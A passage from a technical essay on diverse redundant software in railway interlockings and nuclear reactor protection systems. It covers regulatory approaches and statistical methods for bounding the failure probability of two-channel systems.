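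Neither these accidents nor 40 million flight hours settle whether dissimilar software works. Even if no flight in those hours had suffered a catastrophic control failure, the record would support, with 99 percent confidence, only a rate below about one in 9 million hours, a limit more than 100 times the rate the rules allow. The figure also treats several aircraft models, whose software changed over the years, as a single system.

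Even a much longer record could not separate the benefit of dissimilar programs from everything else that keeps these aircraft safe, including a very strict software development process, several hardware backups for the computers, and pilots who often recover from failures. Comparing them with the 777, which uses one source program, would not isolate the benefit either, because the 777 also has different control laws, different computers and a different final backup. Serious software failures are so rare on all of these aircraft that a difference in accident rates would be hard to detect, and it would have many possible explanations.

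Records of smaller events would be more informative. When an Airbus computer shuts itself down because its two halves disagree, engineers could check whether a mistake in one program caused the disagreement and whether the other program was right. A count of these cases would show how many errors the second program caught. Mistakes shared by both programs would be harder to find, because they would cause no disagreement. Airbus's two examples are useful, but they are not such a count, and they came from engineers describing the benefits of their own design.

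## How do railways and nuclear plants use dissimilar software?

Unlike an airliner in flight, a train can wait at a red signal and a reactor can shut down. Engineers in both industries can therefore design a system to enter a safe state when two channels disagree, without working out which channel is wrong.

The reliability requirement for reactor protection is also easier to meet than aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A protection system has to act only when something goes wrong in the plant, and Littlewood and colleagues expect such demands to come months apart. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to meet a target probability of failure on demand of 0.0001. With one demand a year, a system that just met the target would fail to respond about once in 10,000 years.

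### Safe states and false stops

Railway engineers call a pair of channels "2-out-of-2" if both must agree before a signal can turn green. Like a reactor's 1-out-of-2 shutdown system, this arrangement is dangerous only when both channels are wrong.

The drawback is more false stops. Suppose each channel has a 1 percent chance of missing a needed stop and a 1 percent chance of ordering an unneeded one. If the channels fail independently, as separate electronic breakdowns roughly do, the usual arrangements compare as follows.

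| What it takes to stop the system | Missed stops per million demands | False stops per million occasions when no stop is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Either of two channels | 100 | 19,900 |
| Both of two channels | 19,900 | 100 |
| Any two of three channels | 298 | 298 |
| Any two of four channels | 4 | 592 |

Reactor designers often choose two out of four, which beats a single channel on both counts. But the table covers only independent failures, not mistakes in a program that all four channels run. Even in hardware, failures shared between channels greatly reduce how often each channel can be allowed to fail. Littlewood cites a 2-out-of-3 system that must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If its channels failed independently, each could fail 18 times in 1,000 demands. With a realistic share of common failures, each can fail only about five times.

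A false stop on a railway delays trains, and staff may have to authorize train movements by hand, which carries its own risks. A false shutdown of a reactor loses the operator electricity sales and puts stress on the plant. The fuel also keeps producing heat after the reaction stops, so the reactor stays safe only if cooling continues.

When two channels disagree, a third allows a majority vote, so the trains can keep running. Gerstinger, Kantz and Scherrer, engineers at the signaling supplier Thales in Austria, describe a computer platform that runs with either two or three channels. They consider the two arrangements equally safe and the three-channel one more available. By Bishop's calculation, a three-channel system that votes is up to three times as likely to be unsafe as a two-channel one, but that difference is smaller than the uncertainty about how often two versions fail together.

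### Gothenburg: two programs and one set of rules

An interlocking is equipment that prevents dangerous combinations of signals and points, the movable rails that switch a train between tracks. Before a signal can turn green, the interlocking checks that the track ahead is clear, that the points on the route are locked in position, and that no other train can enter the route from the front or the side. Engineers built these checks out of relays for decades, but relay circuits became hard to modify as the conditions grew more complicated, so Ericsson and Swedish State Railways turned to a computer. They began trial operation in part of the Gothenburg yard in May 1978. *Computerised Interlockings* (Steele, 1989) describes their system as the first computerized interlocking to enter service.

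In *Computer Controlled Interlocking System*, Andersson and Hagelin describe a railway computer that runs two programs designed by separate teams. About once a second, the computer collects the state of every signal, set of points and section of track. Each program then works out a command for every device and adds check digits to it. The computer sends the command from one program with the check digits from the other. Equipment outside the computer compares the two before it carries out the command, so a mismatch cannot turn a signal green. The programs also occupy different parts of the computer's memory, so the comparison catches many hardware faults as well.

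Both programs use copies of the same safety rules, which Ericsson's engineers wrote as a set of equations for each type of device. They also share one set of data about the yard's layout. A wrong equation could therefore make both programs issue the same wrong command, and the comparison would not catch it. To guard against this, signal and traffic experts examined the equations in detail, and the engineers tested them in a simulator. Sweden's rail administration later used an automatic theorem prover to check new releases of the interlocking logic in this system's successors.

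Engineers could also have written the signaling rules twice. *Experimenting with Diversity in the Formal Development of Railway Signalling Systems*, in ERCIM News, describes a project that produced two formal specifications, one of them based on traditional relay diagrams. The case for this is weaker in railways than elsewhere, because signaling engineers have had a long time to find the mistakes in their rules. Bishop considers interlocking a good application for N-version programming because its requirements are well established.

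The next Swedish system kept the two-program design. Nordenfors and Sjoberg (1986), in *Computer-Controlled Electronic Interlocking System, ERILOCK 850*, called software errors the greatest problem in making the system fail safely, and wrote that they had found no way to remove them all. Their design rules still required each program to be so free of errors that the chance of identical errors in both is negligible, but they gave no figure for that chance and no way to measure it. They also described programs from two independent teams as "thereby basically different," in the same year that Knight and Leveson published evidence that separate teams often make the same mistakes.

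Their other precautions are easier to verify. The two programs encode their data differently and compare intermediate results as well as final ones. If the computer stops sending fresh output, the trackside equipment switches to its most restrictive state, so a frozen computer cannot leave a signal green. A second computer runs on standby to limit false stops. It presumably runs the same two programs, so it would help after a hardware failure but would stop at the same point if a programming mistake made them disagree.

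The first of these systems went into operation at Hallsberg, a junction with about 1,500 train movements a day. If each program wrongly refused one movement in 100,000, a single program would hold up five or six trains a year and the pair about 11. A railway can tolerate that many delays, and each wrong refusal would lead engineers to a fault.

### ELEKTRA: a program that checks another program's commands

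Alcatel Austria, whose signaling business later became part of Thales, began developing an interlocking called ELEKTRA in 1985. Its two diverse channels do different jobs. One works out the commands for signals and points. The other, which engineers call a safety bag, holds the safety requirements as a list of rules and tests each command against them. A rule might be that no signal may turn green while any set of points on its route is unlocked. The system carries out a command only if the safety bag accepts it. The developers wrote the safety bag in a language designed for expert systems, which apply if-then rules to a set of facts. An early prototype had between 100 and 200 rules.

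In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the two channels come from very different methods. The command program has to find a correct sequence of actions for a busy station, while the checker only has to recognize a dangerous one. A programmer may mishandle a complicated sequence of movements in the command program, but the checker's programmers can't make the same mistake because they don't program sequences. The remaining common weaknesses are errors in the facts and the rules. If a track sensor wrongly reports that a section is empty, both channels will treat it as empty. If the signaling experts overlook a dangerous situation, the checker will have no rule against it, and the command program may well allow it too.

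The checker can only block commands, so it cannot help if the other program wrongly refuses to clear a signal. A mistake in the checker's rules can also stop trains that were safe to run. Kantz and Koza (1995) report in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* that the designers triplicated the hardware to keep the service running through breakdowns.

ELEKTRA's rules are more promising than the run-time checks that van der Meulen measured on contest programs. Engineers know the conditions for a collision, so they can write rules for them without guessing where programmers will go wrong. Nobody has published a comparable measurement of how many errors ELEKTRA's rules catch.

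The first installation opened in 1989, and about 15 were running by 1995. Thales states that railways in Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria and Switzerland use the system at the highest of the industry's four safety integrity levels. Littlewood and colleagues found no reports, as of 2001, of a catastrophe caused by software design faults in a system with diverse versions, in railways or elsewhere. They consider this weak evidence for diversity, because a single well-made program might have had an equally clean record. Versions did disagree in service, but a disagreement can come from a passing hardware fault or from two correct programs that differ slightly. They see diversity partly as insurance, because software projects vary greatly in quality and a second version protects a railway that has unknowingly bought a bad one.

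### What the European standard recommends

For many years, European suppliers developed railway safety software to the standard EN 50128. Its successor is EN 50716, published by CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, as *Railway Applications* (2023). Neither standard requires diverse versions. In its table of techniques for structuring software, the 2011 edition of EN 50128 rated diverse programming "highly recommended" at the two highest safety integrity levels, so a developer who left it out had to justify the alternative. The standard also approved combinations of techniques for those levels, one of which did not include diverse programming.

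EN 50716 keeps the table and appears to leave the advice on diversity mostly unchanged. An amendment planned for 2026, outlined in EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), would clarify that the table is mainly for software that performs safety functions and does not strictly apply to the tools engineers use to produce it. Some projects voluntarily go further. For example, the work described in ERCIM News also used different compilers and operating systems.

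Suppliers have used this freedom to move away from separately written programs. On the Thales platform, which entered service in 2001, two or three computers run copies of one application and vote on every safety-critical decision. Voting protects against hardware failures, but Thales relies on the development process to protect against programming mistakes. Thales requires a diverse version only when the application runs on a single computer, and developers produce that version by following set diversification rules. Such a version would help expose a faulty processor but would probably repeat any misunderstanding in the original. Gerstinger and colleagues planned more support for software and hardware diversity in the next generation of the platform.

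Siemens has adopted a similar design for interlockings on ordinary commercial computers. *Interlocking in the Cloud* (Steffens, 2024) describes running at least two copies of each safety-critical program in parallel, each with different built-in safety mechanisms. Two copies must agree for safety, and a third keeps the service available. As on the Boeing 777, the diversity is in the mechanisms around the program.

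### Darlington: two programs and two ways to stop a reactor

The four reactors at Darlington, Ontario, are of the Canadian CANDU type, which has two separate shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the reactor. The other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid into the heavy water around the fuel channels. Either can stop the reactor alone. Bishop points out that because each system has its own computers and its own mechanism, nothing has to compare or vote on the results of the two programs. This avoids the risk that a shared voter fails or that correct programs deadlock because their answers differ slightly. Within each system, two of three channels must agree before it acts, to limit false shutdowns.

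Ontario Hydro, which built the plant, had separate teams write the two programs, one mainly in Fortran and the other in Pascal. In the late 1980s, the Canadian regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, was still unsure that either program was correct. On the advice of David Parnas, a software engineer, it had Ontario Hydro verify both. One group of engineers wrote tables of what the software was required to do, a second used the code to write tables of what it actually did, and a third compared the two sets. The work delayed the first reactor's license until 1990. The board allowed the plant to run but wanted the software redesigned so that later changes would be easier to check.

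The plant's two shutdown systems used different languages, teams and physical methods of shutdown, but the regulator still would not accept unverified software in either. Canadian rules at the time allowed each system to be out of action for less than a thousandth of the time. Each had to meet that target by itself, so the reliability of one could not justify weak software in the other.

### Sizewell B: a second system without software

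Sizewell B, which began generating electricity in 1995, has a computer-based primary protection system with four channels, at least two of which must signal a shutdown before the reactor stops. All four run the same software, so a mistake in it could affect every channel. The secondary protection system covers the more frequent kinds of fault. It uses hard-wired magnetic circuits instead of software, so a programming mistake cannot disable both systems. It is also simpler, which lets engineers examine it much more thoroughly.

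The primary system's pfd target of 0.0001 was part of the plant's probabilistic risk assessment. This assessment combines the frequency of each possible fault with the chance that the safety systems will fail to deal with it, then adds up the results to estimate the risk of an accident. Analysts later repeated the calculation with a pfd of 0.001 to see how much the total depended on the original figure. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the risk would still be tolerable, and the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the UK regulator, accepted the higher pfd. A tenfold increase in one system's pfd raises the plant's total risk less than tenfold when another system covers many of the same faults and some accidents have nothing to do with the protection system.

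Littlewood and colleagues write that Sizewell B's primary system completed the 46,000 failure-free demands needed for 99 percent confidence in the original target. The tests justify that confidence only if the simulated demands resemble real ones, which is hard to guarantee for accidents that have never happened. The regulator relied on a failure probability of 0.001 per demand, ten times the original target, which left a margin for that doubt.

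### Why engineers trust functional diversity more than separate coding

In functional diversity, the channels use different measurements and calculations to reach the same end, whereas two programs written to one specification share both. If a reactor's coolant pumps stop, for example, the flow of coolant falls almost at once, and the temperature and pressure then begin to rise. One channel can order a shutdown when the flow is too low, and the other when the pressure is too high.

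This removes several of the causes of coincident failures in the experiments. If the specification gives the wrong limit for the flow, the pressure channel is unaffected, whereas two versions of the flow program would both use the wrong limit. The same is true if every flow meter of one type reads too high. An unusual sequence of flow readings that most programmers mishandle does not affect a program that doesn't receive those readings. The masking effect that Bishop and Pullen found should also weaken, because it depends on both versions receiving the same inputs.

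Bishop argues for diversity at the level of the whole system mainly because the specification itself may be wrong. When several teams work from one specification, their questions and the disagreements between their programs help to find gaps and ambiguities in it. This seldom reveals that the specification calls for the wrong thing, and the result may be "high conformity to the wrong specification." A channel that works on another principle gives some protection against this error too. If the channels use software, writing separate programs takes almost no extra work, since two different calculations need two different programs anyway.

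Although it involved no software, an incident at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey shows the value of a backup that works differently. On 25 February 1983, the protection system signaled a shutdown, but both of the circuit breakers that should have cut power to the control rods stayed closed. Opening either one would have been enough. The breakers were of the same design, and the same part had stuck in both, largely because of poor maintenance. Operators pressed the manual shutdown button within about half a minute. This opened the breakers and stopped the reactor, because the button also energized a separate coil that the automatic signal did not use.

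Functional diversity also has limits. Engineers choose the two measurements by analyzing possible accidents, and an accident they overlook may not affect either measurement as expected. For some accidents, only one measurement changes quickly enough to be useful. The channels may also share less visible dependencies, such as a type of processor, an operating system or a maintenance crew.

The argument for functional diversity does not establish that the channels fail independently. Both channels face the same accident, and some accidents make both more likely to fail, for example when escaping steam damages several kinds of instruments. In Littlewood and Miller's model, such accidents make the covariance of the two channels' difficulties positive. The experiments with separately written programs do not show how large this effect is, because all their versions received the same inputs. Engineers'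 greater trust in functional diversity rests on the reasons above and on operating experience with hardware. Nobody has measured the advantage in an experiment like Knight and Leveson's.

### How American and British regulators treat common failures

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required some diversity before digital protection systems arrived. After Salem, in 1984, it adopted a rule requiring pressurized water reactors to have equipment that can start the backup water supply to the steam generators and stop the turbine if the reactor fails to shut down. This equipment must be separate and different from the normal shutdown system.

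In 1993, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a policy for digital systems. Designers had to assume that a common-cause failure disables the digital protection system during each accident in the plant's safety analysis, and calculate the consequences with realistic assumptions instead of the usual pessimistic ones. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different way to perform that function or achieve the same protection. The backup could be good-quality equipment that did not meet the full standard for safety systems. Operators also needed displays and manual controls that the same failure would not affect.

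The 1993 policy made it unnecessary to estimate how likely a common software failure is, and the experimental evidence supports that choice. Its weakness is that a plant might have to pay for a backup against a failure that would hardly change its overall risk. When Duke Energy replaced the analog protection system at its Oconee plant in South Carolina with a digital one, which the NRC approved in 2010, it also had to provide separate equipment to start emergency cooling if the digital system failed. The industry complained for years that such requirements discouraged plants from replacing aging analog equipment.

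In May 2023, the Commission approved a change to the NRC's policy that its staff had proposed the year before. Designers can still follow the 1993 approach, but they can now also use a risk assessment to show that measures other than a diverse backup, such as particular design techniques, deal adequately with a common failure. The NRC still expects independent displays and manual controls, although a designer may propose another approach if the plant would be equally safe.

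A risk assessment needs a probability for the common failure, and nobody knows how to estimate that well for software. A designer can avoid the problem by assuming that the failure is certain and showing that the plant's risk is still low. This is sound but works only for systems that matter little to the plant's safety. For a main shutdown system, the designer would have to defend a smaller probability or install the backup after all.

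British regulators rely more on numerical limits. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over from the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, expects evidence that the makers of a computer-based safety system followed very good practice and that people independent of them examined and tested the finished product. Even with both, the ONR is reluctant to accept a probability of failure on demand below 0.0001 for a single software-based system, as are nuclear regulators in several other countries.

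The original design of the EPR, the French-designed reactor under construction at Hinkley Point in Somerset, relied heavily on computers for both protection and control. In 2009, the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly objected that the systems were not independent enough of one another. The designers then added a safety system that does not use computers to the British version, as at Sizewell B.

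ONR applies a further limit to any redundant system, whether or not it contains software. Under its safety principles, available data and methods could support a figure of about one failure in 100,000 demands at best for a simple system whose channels might all fail from one cause. For a complex or novel system, the limit may be as high as one in 1,000, the figure that ONR's predecessor accepted at Sizewell B.

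## How much reliability can be claimed for a two-channel system?

British regulators' limits on redundant systems are judgments about whole classes of equipment. An engineer assessing a particular pair of channels may have thousands of test results for each and want to use them to estimate the pair's reliability. The experiments and models show that the engineer cannot simply multiply the two channels' probabilities of failure on demand (pfds).

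### What two separate figures prove

Suppose channel A has a pfd of 0.001 and channel B has a pfd of 0.0005. A 1-out-of-2 system built from them fails only on demands that defeat both channels, and all of those demands defeat B. The system therefore fails on at most 500 demands in a million:

0 ≤ joint pfd ≤ the smaller of the two pfds

The two channels' probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) establish only that the system is at least as reliable as its better channel. If A fails on every demand that defeats B, the system is no more reliable than B alone, and if no demand defeats both, the system never fails. Multiplying the pfds gives one failure in two million demands, a thousand times better than the guaranteed figure of one in 2,000.

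Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, report that researchers have found no simple way to set an upper limit on the correlation between two channels. Industries use conventions instead. Some reject claims of a pfd below a fixed floor, and others assume a fixed β-factor, or common-cause fraction. If engineers assume that 5 percent of B's failures also defeat A, and B's pfd is 0.0005, the pair's pfd is 0.05 × 0.0005, or 25 failures per million demands. Littlewood and colleagues call such methods "rules of thumb" that an industry accepts as cautious enough, perhaps without a solid scientific basis. They add that industries have comparatively little experience with software to base them on.

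Knight and Leveson's data imply a common-cause fraction of about 2 percent, averaged over many programs, and the contest programs imply an average of about 1 percent. But a project that assumed 2 percent and happened to build Knight and Leveson's versions 8 and 20 would have been wrong by a factor of 50, because the fraction for that pair was 100 percent. No experiment supports a particular fraction for a particular pair of industrial programs. Chen and May write that safety cases, the documents in which a developer argues that a system is safe enough, can therefore use diversity only as a qualitative defense.

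### Testing the pair as a whole

Engineers can avoid the question of dependence between the channels by testing the complete system and counting its failures. If its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is p, the chance that it survives n independent demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a pfd of 0.001, that chance falls to about 1 percent after 4,600 demands, so it takes about 4,600 failure-free demands to have 99 percent confidence that the pfd is no higher than 0.001. For small p, the number needed at this confidence level is about 4.6/p, so demonstrating a pfd ten times lower takes ten times as many demands.

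If a simulated demand takes a minute, the 46,000 demands needed for a pfd of 0.0001 take about a month, and the 4.6 million needed for one in a million take almost nine years. A failure during the test makes it longer. If the engineers left the program unchanged, they could still claim a pfd below 0.001 after about 6,600 demands with one failure. In practice they would repair the fault, and the count would have to start again because the repaired program is a new program.

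Aviation's requirement is even stricter, at no more than one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years. Running ten systems at once would reduce that to 52,500 years.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered whether engineers could reach a rate of one failure in a billion hours by removing faults and extrapolating the improvement. They measured the failure rates of six programs after successive repairs and extended each trend to that target. One program would need 17 repairs, and finding the last fault alone would take about 22 billion test cases. Even if the program handled only one input a minute and tests ran a thousand times faster, this would take 42 years. For programs with more typical input rates, testing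 would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

They then asked whether software diversity could avoid such long testing. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million executions, run once a second, and vote. If they fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 90 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent. To narrow the range, engineers would have to measure how often each pair fails together. But every joint failure of two versions is a system failure, so each pair's joint failure rate must be below the target for the whole system. Demonstrating this takes as long as testing the system directly.

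Butler and Finelli see no way to validate a model that would avoid the problem by predicting joint failures from quantities that are easier to measure. Researchers would have to test a large sample of multi-version systems, each for more than 100,000 years, to check that the predictions hold at such low failure rates.

A long test can also seem to support independence when the versions are far from independent. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in 10 million hours, joint failures are a thousand times more frequent than independence predicts. Yet a 100-year test would have about a 92 percent chance of producing no joint failure. Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can therefore refute independence in moderately reliable programs but cannot confirm it in extremely reliable ones.

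### How far past success can stretch

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian inference. An assessor using this method begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe before the test, and updates it with the results. For an assessor who starts with no information about the failure rate, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has this chance of surviving another t hours:

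t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and one chance in 1,001 of surviving another million. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion such hours. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can dispute how to represent having no information, but a different representation would not make up a shortfall of several orders of magnitude. They also defend the aviation requirement of one failure in a billion hours as reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of a failure over 30 years.

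Strong prior beliefs about a system's reliability could make up for a short test, but those beliefs need evidence too. If a development method has met its reliability target in all n of its past projects, an assessor with no other information should put its chance of succeeding in the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance of failure. The same formula applies to diversity, so a company whose previous pairs of programs all had few common failures can't be almost certain that the next pair will too.

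Littlewood and Strigini concluded that designers should avoid relying on complex software for such extreme reliability. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that faster computers make much longer simulated tests feasible. But doubts about the test equipment, and about the oracle that decides whether each answer is correct, matter more as the number of tests grows. If there is a 2 percent chance that the oracle accepts a dangerous wrong answer, more tests cannot remove that doubt. Requirements have also become stricter. The proposed British EPR's protection system needed a pfd of one in a billion, compared with one in 10 million for Sizewell B's.

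### What test results for each channel add

A test of the whole system does not count the occasions when only one channel fails. Engineers can use data on those single-channel failures to tighten the limit on the pair's probability of failure on demand (pfd) without assuming that the channels fail independently. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2003) showed in *Estimating bounds on the reliability of diverse systems* that the limits depend on how each channel's pfd varies between parts of the demand space.

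Suppose a reactor faces two equally common types of demand, loss of coolant flow and loss of electrical power. The table gives invented failure rates per million demands.

| | Loss of flow | Loss of power | All demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 1,900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Channel B | 100 | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| Pair, at most | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Based only on the channels' overall failure rates, the pair could fail up to 1,000 times in a million demands. But the pair can't do worse than its better channel on either type of demand, which lowers the limit to 100. If both channels were weak on the same type, the limit would stay at 1,000.

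This method does not necessarily save any testing. To show with 99 percent confidence that B fails on fewer than 100 in a million losses of flow, engineers would need 46,000 failure-free demands of that type, and they would need as many losses of power to show the same for A. Testing the complete pair to the same standard on a realistic mixture would take 46,000 demands in total. The method is more useful when the channels are existing products with long operating records.

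Bayesian inference can also combine the results of the individual channels with those of the pair. Littlewood and colleagues explained in 2002 why ordinary confidence levels are awkward for this purpose. If channel A passes 100 demands and the complete system passes 50, the standard calculation gives less confidence in the system than in A alone, although a 1-out-of-2 system cannot be less reliable than either of its channels. A Bayesian assessor can build that constraint into the prior.

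They take the pfds used earlier, 0.001 for channel A and 0.0005 for channel B, and assume that long operating records have established both exactly. Before the test, the assessor considers every joint pfd from 0 to 0.0005 equally likely. In 10,000 test demands, A fails ten times and B five times. The table shows what the assessor should then believe about the pair, in failures per million demands, with and without the individual channels' results.

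| Joint failures seen | Even chance of being below: pair's results only | Even chance of being below: channels' results too | 99 percent chance of being below: pair's results only | 99 percent chance of being below: channels' results too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 250 | 250 | 495 | 495 |
| 0 | 70 | 50 | 410 | 245 |
| 1 | 155 | 120 | 465 | 330 |
| 3 | 300 | 283 | 485 | 448 |
| 5 | 375 | 440 | 488 | 489 |

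With no joint failures, the channels' results reduce the 99 percent limit from 410 to 245. B failed five times, and A handled all five of those demands. If A failed on half of the demands that defeat B, that would happen only one time in 32. Littlewood and colleagues took the absence of joint failures as a sign of negative correlation because they expected 2.5 under independence. The correct figure is 10 × 5 / 10,000, or 0.005. Independent channels would therefore almost always have no joint failures, and the result is evidence only against heavy overlap. With five joint failures, the channels' results make the even-odds estimate worse, because every failure of B coincided with a failure of A.

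If neither channel fails in the test, the method raises the even-odds estimate from 250 to 420, so a perfect result makes the assessor more pessimistic. If the channels' pfds really are 0.001 and 0.0005, a demand with no failure is slightly more likely when their failures overlap, because the failures then fall on fewer demands. But channels with those pfds would have at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting through 10,000 demands without a failure, so a sensible assessor would conclude that the pfds were wrong.

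The gain from recording each channel's results is thus less than a factor of two in this case, and it depends on seeing the channels fail. In a safety system, engineers would normally repair the faults that caused those failures, so the earlier results would no longer describe the repaired channels.

### Choosing the worst prior

Choosing the prior is harder. For two channels, it must describe the assessor's beliefs about both pfds and the joint pfd together, and even experts struggle to state these beliefs precisely. The Dirichlet distributions, the most mathematically convenient family of priors, make the channels' results irrelevant.

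Littlewood and colleagues tried a shortcut that sets each channel's probability of failure on demand to the highest value the assessor considers possible. This gave more cautious answers than the full calculation in all their realistic cases, although they could not prove that it always would. It can also be too cautious. In one case with 4,000 demands and one joint failure, the full calculation gave a 95 percent upper limit of 760 failures per million demands. The shortcut gave 2,750, which is higher than the 1,150 they got by ignoring the channels' results.

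Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and others developed in 2011, requires much less from the assessor, who states only a belief they can defend. Of the priors consistent with that belief, the method uses the one that gives the worst result.

Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a two-channel system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no higher than 0.0001, and makes no other claim about it. Before any tests, the most pessimistic prior consistent with this belief puts 90 percent of the probability on a pfd of exactly 0.0001 and the other 10 percent on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10 percent.

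A single successful demand rules out a system that always fails. For each longer test, the worst prior moves the doubtful 10 percent to a pfd that is high enough to do harm but low enough for the system to have survived. If that pfd is q, the chance of failure after n failure-free demands is:

[0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × q(1 − q)ⁿ] / [0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ]

The method uses the value of q that makes this as large as possible.

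| Failure-free demands | Worst value of q | Chance of failure on the next demand, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,090 |
| 460 | 0.0024 | 185 |
| 4,600 | 0.00033 | 109 |
| 46,000 | 0.00012 | 101 |

Testing quickly removes most of the doubt, but the claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) never falls below 0.0001, however long the test. The assessor has not said how far below 0.0001 the pfd might be, so the worst prior always puts the favorable 90 percent of the probability at exactly that value. To claim a lower pfd, the assessor would have to defend another belief, such as a probability that one channel contains no faults.

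This approach applies to the system as a whole, so it does not assume that the channels fail independently. It also makes clear how much of a claim comes from judgment, but an assessor cannot use it to determine whether being 90 percent sure was justified.

### Should engineers quantify software failure at all?

Some engineers reject these calculations. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that most of the models wrongly assume that a program has the same chance of success each time it runs, which is usually false. A program that stores a counter in 16 bits may work 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February could run from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, or 35,040 hours, and fail the next day. They also object that running a million copies for an hour is no evidence that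 one copy will run for a million hours. They accept that the statistics might be valid for a simple interlock that stores nothing between runs.

They would rely instead on better requirements, formal methods (mathematical checks of a design or program) and strict development standards. They point out that no airliner has been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements correctly. Tudor's company makes a formal verification tool, but their argument does not depend on it.

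The examples show the danger of careless counting, but they do not show that probability is the wrong tool. Littlewood and colleagues define a demand as a whole sequence of inputs because a program's behavior depends on what it has stored. If a demand includes everything from start-up to shutdown, the 65,535 successful runs of the counter program are part of a single demand and provide almost no evidence of its reliability. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, four years without a failure give only an even chance of another four without one. The leap-year test also left out a date the program was certain to encounter, so it did not represent real use. This problem is serious for any program that runs continuously in a changing environment, but much less so for a reactor shutdown system that responds to separate emergencies.

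Daniels and Tudor's own case also depends partly on counting accidents. They use the safety record of past aircraft to argue that the development standard is sufficient, which means inferring future risk from past accident frequency. Their count excludes accidents in which the software did what flawed requirements specified, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, although those accidents are part of the risk to passengers.

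Littlewood and Strigini replied to this kind of objection in 2011, arguing that uncertainty about design faults remains whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that two groups who disagree about which development practices are safer are disagreeing about how often accidents will happen. They regard it as "a benefit, not a defect" that a probabilistic argument can reveal how little reason there is for confidence before a system enters service. They also object to people citing their 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit of 0.0001 or 0.00001 for software. The reliability engineers can claim depends on the system, and a nuclear protection program of a few lines is not comparable to an air traffic control network.

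I think the reply is right about the need for probabilities, but it does not make the extreme figures easier to support. For a system that responds to separate demands, engineers can directly test a claimed failure probability of 0.001 or 0.0001 per demand. A claim of one failure in a billion hours would rest almost entirely on the assessor's prior beliefs. Good development practice does not supply the right kind of belief because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, avoiding and removing faults is evidence that a program might contain none, not direct evidence for any particular failure rate above zero.

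## Does a channel that may be free of faults justify a stronger claim?

If a program is simple enough, engineers may be able to argue that it has no dangerous faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) showed that such a claim is much easier to combine with another channel's pfd than a second pfd is. In the paper's 1-out-of-2 system, channel A is complex, so assessors assume that it has faults and estimate its pfd. Channel B is so simple that it may have no faults, and Littlewood and Rushby call it "possibly perfect." The idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, whose primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and whose hard-wired secondary system was far simpler.

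A perfect channel will never fail, however long it is in use. The definition covers only failures that matter for safety, so a channel that logs the wrong time of day could still be perfect. B is either perfect or not, but nobody can be certain which, so the assessor estimates the probability that it is imperfect. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, one can treat writing B as drawing a program at random from those its development process could produce. The probability that B is imperfect is then the chance of drawing a program that fails on at least one demand.

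### Why the two probabilities can be multiplied

Let pA be A's pfd and pB the probability that B is imperfect, and suppose for now that the assessor knows both numbers exactly. A random demand then leads to one of four situations.

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A handles the demand | System works | System works |
| A fails on the demand | System works | System may fail |

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does, which gives:

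system pfd ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails | B is imperfect) × pB

The next step removes the condition. Whether A fails depends on which demand arrives. Whether B is imperfect depends on the program its team wrote, and the answer is the same for every demand. Learning that B is imperfect therefore tells us nothing about which demand will come next, so the chance that A fails is still pA:

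system pfd ≤ pA × pB

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain this with two urns. One urn holds every possible demand, with a black ball for each demand on which A fails. The other holds every program that B's team might have written, with a black ball for each imperfect program. The two draws are independent, so the chance of two black balls is the product of the two probabilities.

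The same reasoning does not work for two ordinary channels, because whether A fails and whether B fails both depend on the same randomly selected demand.

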